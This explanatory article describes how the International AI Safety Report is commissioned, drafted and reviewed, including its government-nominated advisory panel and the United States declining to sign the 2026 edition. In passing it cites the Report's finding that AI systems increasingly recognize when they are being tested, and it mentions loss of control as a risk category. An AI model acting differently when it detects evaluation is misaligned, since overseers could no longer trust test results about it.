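# How governments and experts review the International AI Safety Report

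## What the International AI Safety Report is and who produces it

The International AI Safety Report (the Report) is a recurring scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. It summarizes published research on what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how people can manage those risks, but it does not recommend policies. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, chairs the work. The UK government commissioned the Report and supplies most of its administrative staff, and about thirty governments each nominate someone to comment on the drafts. The Report so far consists of an interim report, two full reports and two shorter updates.

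The second full report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is about 150 pages long, excluding references. After a chapter on AI capabilities and how they might develop by 2030, it sorts risks into malicious use (such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons), malfunctions (including people losing control of AI systems), and systemic effects (such as those on jobs). A long final chapter covers risk management. The report is meant to help governments with what it calls the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. It does not recommend either course. For example, it notes that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but does not advise legislators on whether to make such frameworks compulsory.

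The 2026 edition covers a narrower range of topics than the January 2025 edition, which also included bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. It is limited to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio explains in the foreword that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower Report better complements other efforts, including a new United Nations scientific panel on AI. The scope also affects what governments can dispute when they comment on drafts, because the Report makes no findings on topics outside it.

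Every full edition also includes a claim of independence. In the forewords to the interim and January 2025 editions, Bengio thanked the UK government for agreeing that the scientists writing the Report should have "complete independence". The UK government's web page for the January 2025 edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), states, "There was no industry or government influence over the content." Yet governments asked for the Report, one of them staffs it, and their nominees read it before publication. Whether the claim is true depends on who makes the appointments and who makes each decision.

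### The Bletchley mandate

The Report began at the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union undertook to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of "frontier" AI, roughly the most capable general-purpose models of the day. On the second day, the UK, as chair of the summit, announced the report in a separate statement, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The declaration does not mention a report.

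According to the statement, the countries represented had agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on frontier AI. The UK had commissioned Bengio to chair it and would set up a secretariat. A group of leading AI academics would support him, and a panel of representatives from the attending countries and other partner countries would advise. The statement said the report would summarize the best existing research, with no new material and no policy or regulatory recommendations, and would be ready before the next summit.

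This is a weak mandate. The countries agreed to support a report, but the statement created no international body to own it and left the host to appoint the chair. Bengio has described the arrangement in two ways. In *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK* (2023), an announcement by Mila, the Montreal research institute Bengio founded, the new chair was honoured "to have been appointed by the UK Government". *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, on Bengio's personal website, instead describes an international mandate that followed a resolution of 30 countries with the EU and the UN. Both descriptions are fair, since the countries supported the report collectively but the UK appointed its chair.

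### The publications so far

The working title, "State of the Science", lasted three months. On 1 February 2024 the government renamed the project the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety, and it took its present name with the first full edition in January 2025.

| Publication | Date | Experts contributing | Summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | 75 | AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 |
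| First full report | 29 January 2025 | 96 | AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | No separate total | None |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | No separate total | None |
| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | Over 100 | India AI Impact Summit, 2026 |

The first two totals come from the editions themselves, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, Fox and colleagues, 2024) and *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Fox and colleagues, 2025). They need some care because they include the governments' nominees as well as the writers and advisers. The press release for the 2026 edition, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, overstates the authorship by crediting it to over 100 independent experts. The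 edition lists 33 writers under Bengio, and its executive summary describes the hundred or so as having given guidance, "including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations". Some nominees have been ministry officials, so "independent" here cannot mean independent of government.

The Key Updates were introduced in autumn 2025 because the field was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", according to the foreword to the first update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). Writing for the first full report, for example, closed on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI shared test results for a new model, o3, that were well above anything the writers had seen, and Bengio added a note at the front telling readers that AI had gained capabilities since the text was finished.

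No further edition or update appears to have come out between February and early December 2026, and nobody seems to have announced one. The arrangements for running the series are provisional. In January 2025 the UK government said it had agreed with the participating countries that it would keep providing the secretariat until they settled on "a suitable long-term international home", and that Bengio would stay as chair for 2025. Bengio was still chair when the 2026 edition appeared, and there has been no public sign since then of a successor, a formal renewal or a permanent home.

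Kanishka Narayan, the minister who wrote the UK foreword to the 2026 edition, was then in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By September 2026, a letter from members of parliament, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), was addressed to Narayan at the Cabinet Office and a new business department. Bengio has taken on a second assessment as co-chair of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Mila. The next summit in the series takes place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the announcement from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, does not mention the Report.

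### Who takes part, and who appoints them

The UK government chose the Chair, who chooses the writers and the senior advisers. Each participating government or international organisation chooses its own member of the advisory panel.

Bengio, as Chair, has ultimate responsibility for the Report and the final decision on its scope, its writers and its wording.

The writing team drafts the text. For the 2026 edition, it had two lead writers (Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl), three chapter leads, and 28 others who wrote or helped to write individual sections. Most came from universities, think tanks and research non-profits, though one came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a research funder that the UK government set up.

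The senior advisers are prominent researchers who guide the writers and review the draft. The 24 advisers in 2026 included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Arvind Narayanan. Bengio chooses them, though their title makes them easy to mistake for the governments' advisers.

The governments' advisers sit on the Expert Advisory Panel (the Panel), which comments on drafts and advises the Chair on content. Its members are nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the UN and, since the first full report, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that mostly serves richer economies. Bengio and colleagues describe the Panel's contribution to the 2026 edition as "technical feedback only".

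The Secretariat runs the process. It is split between Mila and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The Secretariat recruits writers, assembles and convenes the Panel, collates the Panel's comments and coordinates the edits that follow. In 2026 the Institute supplied nine people and Mila five, so objections from foreign governments' nominees go to a team made up mostly of British government staff.

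The last group is the external reviewers, who are subject specialists, companies and civil society organisations that comment on the Report but don't belong to the Panel or the senior advisers. The 2026 acknowledgements name 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the Report assesses. The published rules don't cover how these reviewers are selected.

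### The principles and procedures

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety: principles and procedures* (2024) sets out those rules in 33 numbered paragraphs. The government published it on 1 February 2024, the day it announced the Panel, and later described the rules as "agreed by the Chair and Expert Advisory Panel". The government does not specify whether the members agreed to the text before or after publication.

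The first part covers aims and standards. It says the process should be open, as far as government confidentiality and security allow. Contributors should hold a range of views, and their interests should be public. Writers should state where experts agree and, where experts disagree, explain why. Sources must be high-quality but need not be peer-reviewed, since the field moves fast. Reports are to be "neutral on policy issues". The second part sets out the powers and duties of the Chair, the writers, the Panel and the Secretariat, and ends with a procedure for disputes within the Panel.

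The UK government's press release of the same day, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, called the principles "inspired by best practice in similar initiatives such as those of the IPCC". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the UN body that assesses climate science for governments, and Bengio also names it as an inspiration. But the principles never mention the IPCC, and the press release does not identify which IPCC practices the drafters borrowed.

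Paragraph 14 of the document also calls for the principles and procedures to be "reviewed and updated ahead of publication of further reports". Paragraph 15 limits everything after it to the first two iterations of the first report, which became the interim report of May 2024 and the full report of January 2025, originally planned for the end of 2024. The aims and standards come before paragraph 15, but all the organisational rules come after it, including the Chair's final say and the procedure for disputes. Read strictly, the organisational rules therefore do not govern the 2026 edition, and a revision was due before that edition appeared.

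The UK government does not seem to have published a later version of its rules, *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel and principles and procedures* (2024). In October 2025, the update log on the rules' web page listed only one change since they were first published, a new list of Panel members on 4 July 2025.

Some evidence suggests that the 2024 rules stayed in use nevertheless. After the July 2025 change, the page still presented them as the basis on which the Panel advises, next to a line about the forthcoming second report. The disclaimer in the 2026 edition repeats paragraph 16 of the rules almost word for word, giving the Chair "ultimate responsibility" and oversight "from beginning to end", and the main roles are the same. However, the 2026 edition does not cite the rules when describing its process, and practice now includes chapter leads, Key Updates, an OECD seat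 on the Panel, and review by companies and civil society, none of which appear in the 2024 text.

The 2024 text sets out the rules for the interim report and the first full report. Any written rules for the 2026 edition are not public, so the 2024 text is the best available guide to that edition's process.

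## The order in which a draft is reviewed

People outside the writing team reviewed drafts of the 2026 edition at two main points. Subject specialists commented on early drafts. The writers then produced a "consolidated draft", which went to the Panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society organisations. The writing team and the Chair then considered the comments and changed the text where they thought it appropriate. Bengio and colleagues describe this order briefly at the front of the edition, without dates.

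The 2024 rules describe a process that involves only the Panel, which meets at least twice during the development of each report, comments on drafts, and later receives a near-final version. The 2026 account does not mention meetings or a near-final version. The fullest sequence that can be pieced together from the two documents is scope, early drafts, consolidated draft, revision, near-final version, and publication. Possibly no single edition went through all six steps in exactly that form.

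### Setting the scope

Governments' nominees help shape the report's scope before there is a draft. In the foreword to the interim report, Bengio thanked the Panel for "initially shaping the report's scope and later providing feedback on the full draft". *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, also lists shaping the scope among the Panel's tasks for the 2026 edition. The nominees only advise at this stage, since the 2024 rules leave the decision to the Chair.

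Planning for the 2026 edition ran from February to July 2025. Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the previous edition, and Sören Mindermann, its scientific lead, advised Bengio during this phase and became consultants to the team in July. Bengio writes that the Report was narrowed to emerging risks after "extensive consultation", but does not say who was consulted or when.

The Panel was probably part of that consultation, though its membership was still incomplete when planning ended. On 4 July 2025, the UK government's list of Panel members still showed Australia as "Awaiting nomination". Anyone nominated after that date would presumably have joined after the outline was settled. The 2024 rules don't stop a Panel member from asking for a new topic later, but a chapter on copyright, for example, is harder to add once about thirty people are writing from an outline that doesn't include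 it.

### Early drafts

The first outside readers are specialists whom the writers choose. The lead writer, Stephen Clare, said in an interview for The AI Policy Podcast, *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026), that the team had picked "many informal reviewers" for their expertise and asked them to review specific sections. The acknowledgements in the 2026 edition name 71 informal reviewers, who are most likely the "external subject-matter experts" mentioned in the official account.

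These specialists seem to have received individual sections rather than the whole Report, which lets an expert on cyberattacks check the cyberattack section without waiting for the one on labour markets. By the time a draft reaches the Panel, readers chosen by the writers have already reviewed its technical claims. A nominee who disputes one of those claims may therefore be disputing something that several specialists have accepted.

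The 2024 rules don't require anyone outside the project to check a section before the Panel receives it. They do provide for senior advisers who give the writers "direction, advice, and support", which could include reading early text.

### The consolidated draft

The consolidated draft has the widest readership of any version before publication. Bengio and colleagues list the Panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society organisations together as reviewers of one draft. This suggests governments' nominees and AI companies read the same version, perhaps at the same time, although the wording would also fit if they received it at different times.

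Clare told The AI Policy Podcast that "hundreds of people" had reviewed the document, though he did not know the exact number. The published lists roughly support this. The informal reviewers, senior advisers and Panel seats add up to 127 people, and one reader from each of the 48 companies and civil society organisations would bring the total to 175. "Hundreds" is therefore accurate if some of those organisations assigned several readers, as a company the size of Microsoft could easily have done.

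The Panel's comments go through the Secretariat, but at least some company comments reached the section writers directly. Stephen Casper, who led the section on technical safeguards, recalled going through industry feedback in person, including objections to a paragraph in the opening chapter. He also spoke of "rounds of feedback", which could refer to the early and consolidated drafts or mean that reviewers saw the consolidated draft more than once.

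The 2024 rules treat meetings as the main way for the Panel to comment. Bengio chairs them, and members give feedback on drafts "through these meetings". The rules require at least two meetings for "each Report", but they count the interim report and the first full report as one. Read literally, two meetings between the start of the work and January 2025 would have been enough. The UK government does not appear to have published minutes or the number of meetings held for any edition.

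### The near-final version

Under the 2024 rules, the Chair decides if the Panel cannot reach consensus in its meetings. As the last step, the Secretariat shares a near-final version with the Panel, and members who still disagree can have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix. This timing makes sense because members need to see the wording that resulted from the Chair's decision before they can decide whether to object to it.

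It is unclear whether this step was kept in 2026. The official account goes directly from the consolidated draft to the writers' and Chair's consideration of comments, without mentioning a near-final version. The account is brief and may omit the step. If there was no near-final version, nominees would have had no assured opportunity to see how the Chair had settled a dispute before publication.

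Under the rules, only the Panel is entitled to see the text again after commenting on it. Senior advisers, companies and civil society organisations may therefore not have learned what happened to their comments until the report was published.

The review has no separate stage for members of the public. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, criticised the original process for having no mechanism to receive and consider the public's views. One of the paper's 24 authors, Kwan Yee Ng, had helped to write the interim report. The 2026 account does not mention an open call for comments.

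### How the editions differ

The review became broader with each full edition, but a smaller group reviewed the two Key Updates. The table's column of other reviewers excludes the Panel and the senior advisers, who contributed to all five publications.

| Publication | Review stages on record | Other reviewers named | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Panel on scope, then on full draft; near-final version due under the rules | 5 UK organisations, 3 individuals | About 6 months from commissioning |
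| First full report, January 2025 | Panel on drafts and near-final version, as the rules require; companies and civil society | 19 civil society organisations, 14 companies, 7 others | About 8 months after the interim report |
| First Key Update, October 2025 | Technical feedback from Panel; order of stages not given | 5 individuals | Not public |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | Technical feedback from Panel; order of stages not given | 3 individuals | Not public |
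| Second full report, February 2026 | Specialists on early drafts; Panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society on consolidated draft | 71 individuals, 30 civil society organisations, 18 companies | About 12 months, including planning |

The interim report had the tightest schedule of the three longer publications. Bengio counted six months from the Bletchley summit to publication, but the Panel had only the 15 weeks to 17 May if its work began when the UK government announced it on 1 February 2024. In that time the nominees had to advise on the scope, wait for the writers to produce a full draft, comment on it, read a near-final version and decide whether to record a differing view. Pouget and colleagues, who put the usual length of an IPCC assessment at five to seven years, praised the result as "no small feat, given the limited time and resources available".

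Few outsiders commented on the interim report. It thanks five UK-based organisations, including the AI Safety Institute, which hosted the Secretariat, but no companies. Publishing it partly made up for this, because it was always meant to be the basis for a fuller report. Bengio wrote in the foreword that "feedback is precious" and promised to incorporate further evidence and viewpoints in the final version. In effect, the interim report was a public draft of the January 2025 edition, though it had no formal channel for comments.

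Writing of the January 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024, about six and a half months after the interim report, and the edition was published 55 days later, on 29 January. Bengio and colleagues do not explain how the team used those 55 days. The Panel may have read the near-final version then, or it may have read it before December, leaving the remaining weeks for corrections and design.

At least one part of the edition, the Chair's note about o3, was still being written in January, since it also discusses R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released that month. Bengio wrote the note in the first person and added his judgement that the pace of AI progress may remain high or even accelerate. The front matter does not indicate whether the Panel or the senior advisers saw the note before publication.

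Bengio had the power as Chair to add the note, and the edition would have looked dated at publication without the o3 results. But the note also changed how readers should interpret findings that reviewers had already commented on. A shorter gap between the end of writing and publication would make such additions less likely, but it would also give the Panel less time to read the final text.

The 2026 edition had the longest schedule, but only part of that time was available for review. If drafting started when planning ended in July 2025, the writers had six to seven months to write about 150 pages, send sections to specialists, assemble the consolidated draft, collect comments from the Panel and dozens of organisations, and revise. The front matter gives no end date for writing. The same team published both Key Updates during those months.

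### The review of the Key Updates

The Key Updates went to the Panel. Both describe its contribution in the same words as the 2026 edition and refer readers to that edition's membership list. They also list 23 senior advisers, all of whom also served on the full edition. Neither Update gives the order in which these people read the text, or mentions a consolidated draft or a near-final version.

The shorter format seems to have cut the review by companies and civil society. The full editions published before and after the Updates name dozens of such organisations, while the Updates name none. Bengio and colleagues thank five individuals for comments on the first Update and three for comments on the second. Some organisations may have commented without being thanked, but the most likely explanation is that the team kept the Panel and the senior advisers as reviewers, consulted a few specialists,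 and left out the organisations to save time.

The second Update covers how developers manage risk, and it names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having released models with extra protections because their tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons. Under the process for the Updates, developers had no formal opportunity to comment on this text or correct factual errors about their own practices. Readers who worry about industry influence may prefer that process. All three companies later reviewed the 2026 edition.

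The first Update cites test scores as of August 2025 and appeared on 15 October, so the writers had at most eleven weeks to draft that passage, have it reviewed and finish it.

The second Update came out 41 days after the first, and the 2026 edition 70 days after that. Work on the three texts must have overlapped, since they had the same lead writers and most of the same Secretariat staff. Panel members, most of whom have other jobs, were asked for technical feedback on three publications that appeared within 16 weeks.

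The February 2026 edition repeats some findings from the Updates, such as the second Update's count of companies with safety frameworks. All eight specialists thanked in the Updates are also among the full edition's 71 informal reviewers. Some reviewers of the 2026 draft may therefore have been commenting on findings that the team had already published under the Report's name, which would have been more awkward to correct.

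### What the writers have disclosed about the schedule

Clare and Casper's interview is the most detailed public account of the review by people who wrote the Report, but it contains no timetable. Clare explained who the reviewers were, and Casper described reading their comments. Clare then offered to "talk a bit more about what that review looked like", but the host, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, replied that the point was clear enough and turned to the Report's scope.

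Several basic facts about the 2026 edition do not appear to be public:

- the date on which the consolidated draft went out
- the deadline for comments, and whether it was the same for every group
- the number of rounds
- the number of comments, in total or from the Panel
- whether the Panel received a near-final version

The drafts are not public either, so outsiders cannot tell what changed between the consolidated draft and the published text. The 2024 rules set the aim of an open process, which the Report's producers have met for the general order of the stages but not for the schedule.

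The deadlines matter most for judging the governments' part in the review. A nominee with six weeks to read the draft could send chapters to several ministries and return a coordinated national response, while one with six days could do little more than read it alone and flag obvious errors.

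## The panel nominated by governments, and what taking part commits them to

Each country or international organisation with a seat on the Panel decides who fills it. Under the UK government's 2024 rules, participation "is determined by nominations from nations." Bengio's final say as Chair does not cover who joins the Panel, and nothing in the published rules would allow him to refuse a government's nominee, even one he thought unqualified.

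The rules don't set qualifications or a fixed term either. Nominees don't have to be scientists, hold a particular rank or work outside government. The Secretariat leads the formation of the Panel by working with "the appropriate nations", so its staff could presumably suggest a name or discourage a poor choice in private. There is no public information on whether they have done so. The rules also call for a review of the membership after each summit, but they don't specify who should carry it out or on what grounds a member could lose a seat.

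The 2024 rules give the right to nominate to the UN and the nations "present" at the Bletchley summit, while the UK government's list of Panel members refers to nations that were "invited". Seats went to 30 countries, the 28 that had adopted the Bletchley Declaration plus Mexico and New Zealand. The OECD was added later, so the Panel can grow, but there is no published procedure for a country that wants to join. More than 160 UN member states have no nominee of their own. They are linked to the Panel through the UN's nominee, Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, and countries such as Poland and Sweden are also linked through the nominees of the EU and the OECD.

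### Who the nominees are

Bengio and colleagues named all 33 nominees in the January 2025 edition and gave a post or employer for each. The table sorts them by post or employer.

| Main post | Number | Nominated by |
|---|---|---|
| National government official | 11 | Canada, France, Italy, Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria, Switzerland, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States |
| Official of an international organisation | 3 | EU, OECD, UN |
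| Public agency or state advisory body | 5 | Ireland, Israel, Netherlands, Saudi Arabia, Singapore |
| University or research institute | 8 | Australia, Brazil, Chile, China, Germany, India, Republic of Korea, Spain |
| Company | 3 | Japan, Mexico, Philippines |
| Unclear | 3 | Indonesia, Rwanda, Ukraine |

Fourteen of the Panel's 33 members (42%) were officials working directly for a national government or an international organisation. Counting the five members from public agencies and advisory bodies as officials too brings the total to 19 (58%).

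The three unclear cases are nominees from bodies that seem only partly governmental. Hammam Riza, Indonesia's nominee, is president of an organisation for collaborative AI research and industrial innovation. Rwanda's Crystal Rugege runs the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, and Oleksii Molchanovskyi chairs an expert committee on the development of AI in Ukraine. It is unclear from their titles whether the state employs them. If it employs all three, officials in the broad sense make up two thirds of the Panel.

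Some of the other placements are debatable too. Yi Zeng, China's nominee, is a professor at a state institution, the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Haroon Sheikh is a researcher at the Netherlands' Scientific Council for Government Policy, which exists to advise the Dutch government. Andrea Monti, "Legal Expert" for an Italian undersecretary, could be a civil servant or an outside lawyer on contract. Moving any one of them would change the totals by only one person, so the overall split would change little. Job titles are also only a rough guide to how freely someone comments, since a professor may consult the ministry that nominated them and a ministry's scientific adviser may not.

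The nominees also differ a good deal in rank and background. Gill is a UN under-secretary-general, while Noora AlMalek, the United Arab Emirates' nominee since mid-2025, is an associate project manager in the government's AI office. The panel includes professors who work on AI, a lawyer, and a Turkish director general for EU and foreign relations. The Report usually calls them all "experts", which is accurate only if the term includes expertise in government.

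Three governments nominated people from business. Japan's nominee, Hiroaki Kitano, is chief technology officer of Sony, and the Mexican and Philippine nominees came from smaller firms, LobsterTel and CirroLytix. None of these companies is among the 14 listed as reviewers of the January 2025 edition, so that list omits some people from companies who read the drafts.

Angela McLean, the UK government's Chief Scientific Adviser, took the UK's seat in February 2024, according to the government's announcement of the first members. By January 2025 it had passed to Chris Johnson, chief scientific adviser in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The AI Safety Institute, which supplied most of the Secretariat, was part of the same department, so one of the department's officials was commenting on drafts while others were collating the comments.

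### One seat, several commentators

A nominee can also pass on the views of people who aren't on the Panel. Ciarán Seoighe, deputy chief executive of the funding agency Research Ireland, was Ireland's nominee for the January 2025 edition. In an interview for Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'* (2025), he described his role as connecting Ireland's AI experts to the Report. He named three of them, all at Irish universities: Barry O'Sullivan in Cork, and Susan Leavy and Alan Smeaton in Dublin.

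Seoighe said the Irish experts were particularly vocal about including the effects of AI on fundamental human rights. He told Silicon Republic that Ireland had flagged the point in earlier drafts and that "the team in the UK" addressed it in later versions. His wording suggests that, to a nominee, the people handling the comments looked like a British team.

Seoighe recalled that Leavy had joined "the core writing group", but the edition lists her as a senior adviser. She could therefore advise the writers directly and also contribute to the same draft through Ireland's nominee. This is not improper, but it means a count of reviewers by category can include one person's opinion twice.

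The 2024 rules neither require nominees to consult anyone nor forbid it. Seoighe's account is the only detailed one by a nominee that appears to be public, and the 33 nominees may not all have worked the same way. An AI professor with enough time could comment alone. But the many officials without a technical background would have had good reason to ask for help, and several people may well have worked on a comment from, say, the Swiss economics department. The published list names one person per seat and doesn't show who, if anyone, helped them.

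Some countries had channels besides the Panel. Bronwyn Fox of the University of New South Wales held Australia's seat, and the Temporary AI Expert Group, which advised the Australian government, is listed among the civil society reviewers of the January 2025 edition.

### Changes of membership

The Panel's membership changed in six of 33 seats between the January 2025 edition and the UK government's list of 4 July 2025. By the 2026 edition, two more seats had new members and one seat was no longer listed.

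| Seat | January 2025 | July 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Bronwyn Fox | Awaiting nomination | Liming Zhu |
| France | Guillaume Avrin | Guillaume Avrin | New nominee |
| Ireland | Ciarán Seoighe | Ciarán Seoighe | New nominee |
| Kenya | Nusu Mwamanzi | Mary Kerema | Mary Kerema |
| OECD | Jerry Sheehan | Audrey Plonk | Audrey Plonk |
| Philippines | Dominic Vincent Ligot | Awaiting nomination | New nominee |
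| United Arab Emirates | Marwan Alserkal | Noora AlMalek | Noora AlMalek |
| United States | Saif M. Khan | Abby Warren | No nominee listed |

The last column comes mostly from the author list of *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) posted online on 24 February. The list has 92 names, 32 of them Panel nominees, but doesn't give their countries. Four of the nominees are new since July 2025. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026*, a web page introducing the edition, identifies one of them, Zhu, a research director at the national science agency CSIRO, as Australia's representative. By elimination, the other three (Leandro Angelo Aguirre, Jonathan Collas and Aoife McLysaght) must hold the French, Irish and Philippine seats.

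Twenty-five of the 33 nominees from January 2025 were still on the Panel a year later, a fair amount of continuity given that members serve alongside their main jobs. Most members had therefore reviewed at least one full edition before they saw the 2026 draft.

In July 2025, the UK government described the Panel as consisting of nominated representatives from 30 nations, although two of those nations had no representative at the time. A country apparently keeps its place while its seat is vacant, so any total of "30 countries" may include some without a current representative.

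The July list also appears to contain a copying error. It gives Kyoung Mu Lee, the Korean nominee, the Nigerian nominee's job title, technical adviser to the minister of communications. The January edition lists Lee at Seoul National University. Anyone classifying the members from the July list alone would count one official too many.

### What taking part commits a government to

Taking part formally commits a government to little. The 2024 rules do not require it to accept the findings, act on them or contribute money, and the Report makes no recommendations. A government's nominee can read drafts early and speak in the meetings, and the rules for the first editions also give the government the option of printing a differing view.

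According to the UK government's membership page, Panel members "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". The 2024 rules contain no such duty, and the page applies it to the members, not to the governments that nominated them. Seoighe's interview, published the day after the January 2025 edition, and the Australian government's web page are examples of such promotion. A nominee who disagreed with the findings would presumably keep quiet, since there is no sign of a penalty for doing so.

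The first Key Update, published by Bengio and colleagues in October 2025, states that the Panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the Report nor its Panel endorses "any particular policy or regulatory approach". The second Key Update and the 2026 edition repeat both sentences. The January 2025 edition included neither in its description of the Panel, and introduced the nominees only as experts who had contributed.

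Bengio and colleagues don't explain the change. It helps governments, because nobody can cite a nominee's presence as evidence that, for example, the Indian or Japanese government favours compulsory safety testing. It also supports the Report's claim that governments did not dictate its content. Either would be reason enough for the change, though the new wording may only have made explicit what everyone involved already understood.

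The two sentences rule out an endorsement of policy but leave open whether the Panel agrees with the scientific findings, such as the claim that AI systems increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. "Technical" is also an odd description of the Irish comments on human rights, which concerned what kinds of harm the Report ought to mention. The phrase summarizes what the Panel provided and does not appear to limit what nominees may raise.

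The disclaimer at the front of the January and October 2025 editions stated that the Report "does not represent" the views of any of the governments that supported its development. In the 2026 edition, the wording is "does not necessarily represent". This allows that some governments may agree with the text, but still commits none of them to it.

The 2024 rules guarantee shared authorship credit to the writers and senior advisers, but not to the Panel. Yet the online author list of the 2026 edition includes all 32 Panel nominees, who make up more than a third of the names. A ministry official can therefore be listed as an author even though, according to the report's disclaimer, the text may not represent the views of that official or the ministry.

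### What "backed by" means

Publicity for the Report has tended to suggest a stronger commitment. The press release for the 2026 edition from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report describes it as "backed by an Expert Advisory Panel", whose members were nominated by governments and international bodies. This means that the Panel backs the Report, not that the nominating governments and bodies do. The wording is easy to misread, and at least one news report said that countries and organisations backed the Report.

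TIME's *AI could reshape clinical trials and the business of pharma*, an issue of the magazine's AI newsletter published the same day as the report, went further by calling the 2026 edition "intergovernmental" and "cosigned by 30 governments and international organizations". The governments' formal role ended with nominating people to comment on the report, which is much less than cosigning it.

Official announcements have added to the confusion from the start. In February 2024, Bengio said in the UK government's press release that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration "will all have a hand in its writing". In fact, writers appointed by Bengio wrote the report, and the countries' nominees reviewed it. That May, the UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* described the interim report as "new research supported by over 30 nations". The report synthesized existing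 research, and the Panel had exactly 30 national seats.

It is reasonable to say that governments "backed" the report in a modest sense. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support producing a report, most of them then nominated someone to review it, and they allowed their names to appear at the front. The word would be misleading if it implied that 29 governments had read the 2026 edition and accepted its conclusions.

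A few governments have come closer to endorsing the Report publicly. The UK and French ministers responsible for AI signed a joint foreword to the January 2025 edition, which they were "pleased to present". Kanishka Narayan for the UK and Ashwini Vaishnaw for India each wrote one for the 2026 edition. Vaishnaw singled out some of the approaches the edition describes as practical, including "if-then" commitments, in which a developer agrees in advance to apply specific safeguards if a model shows a given dangerous capability. In these forewords, governments speak in their own name, but they are the country that commissioned the Report and the hosts of the next summit. The other governments on the Panel published nothing equivalent in either edition.

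### The United States in 2026

The United States is the only country to have been dropped from the list between the two full editions. Its nominee in January 2025 was Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce. The writing of that edition was finished under President Biden, and it was published nine days after President Trump took office, so Khan's inclusion is weak evidence of the new administration's attitude.

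In the July 2025 list, the US nominee was Abby Warren, deputy general counsel for AI and technology at the Department of Commerce. The rules allowed governments to nominate a lawyer, and others had also nominated non-scientists. Her nomination suggests that the Trump administration, or at least the department, was still willing to take part almost six months into the president's term. The Key Updates of October and November 2025 both referred to a Panel of 30 countries.

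The edition of 3 February 2026 lists 29, and the United States is not among them. TIME reported that day, drawing on an article by TIME's Harry Booth, that the Trump administration had "declined to sign off" on the Report. Bengio confirmed the decision to Booth and said the US had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment, and the US government does not appear to have explained the decision since.

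Two explanations are plausible, and Booth's reporting did not settle which was right. One is that the administration may have objected to something in the text. It had seen drafts before it declined, which is consistent with this, but neither side has identified a disputed passage. If a single passage was the problem, the 2024 rules offered a milder option, a printed objection, which Ireland had used in the interim report without leaving the Panel.

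The other explanation is a general retreat from international commitments. The US left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. On AI, CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes a UN Security Council debate in September 2025 at which the US opposed "any and all multilateral AI governance initiatives". The Report recommends no policies, so it is not a governance initiative in the usual sense, but an administration with this position might not have cared about the difference.

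A general retreat fits the timing better, but it doesn't easily explain why the US commented on drafts at all. Perhaps officials routinely sent technical comments, and someone more senior later decided against having the country's name on the result. Something similar happened in the summer of 2026, when the UN panel that Bengio co-chairs presented its preliminary report. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* says the US took part only "at the working level", through a senior adviser from the White House science office. But neither the CSIS article nor the Brookings one is about the Report, and the reason for the February 2026 decision remains unknown.

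It is also unclear what there was to sign. The 2024 rules do not provide for governments to sign, vote on or adopt the report. No other government seems to have published a signed statement of approval for the 2026 edition, and the edition does not mention any.

This most likely means that the US declined to have its name and its nominee's name on the published version. The country list at the front omits the US, and the online author list omits its nominee. The Secretariat may have asked each government to confirm its entry before publication, and Bengio or Booth may have called this "signing". Such a request would be natural when officials' names were about to appear on a report about a politically sensitive technology, but if the Secretariat made one, it is not public.

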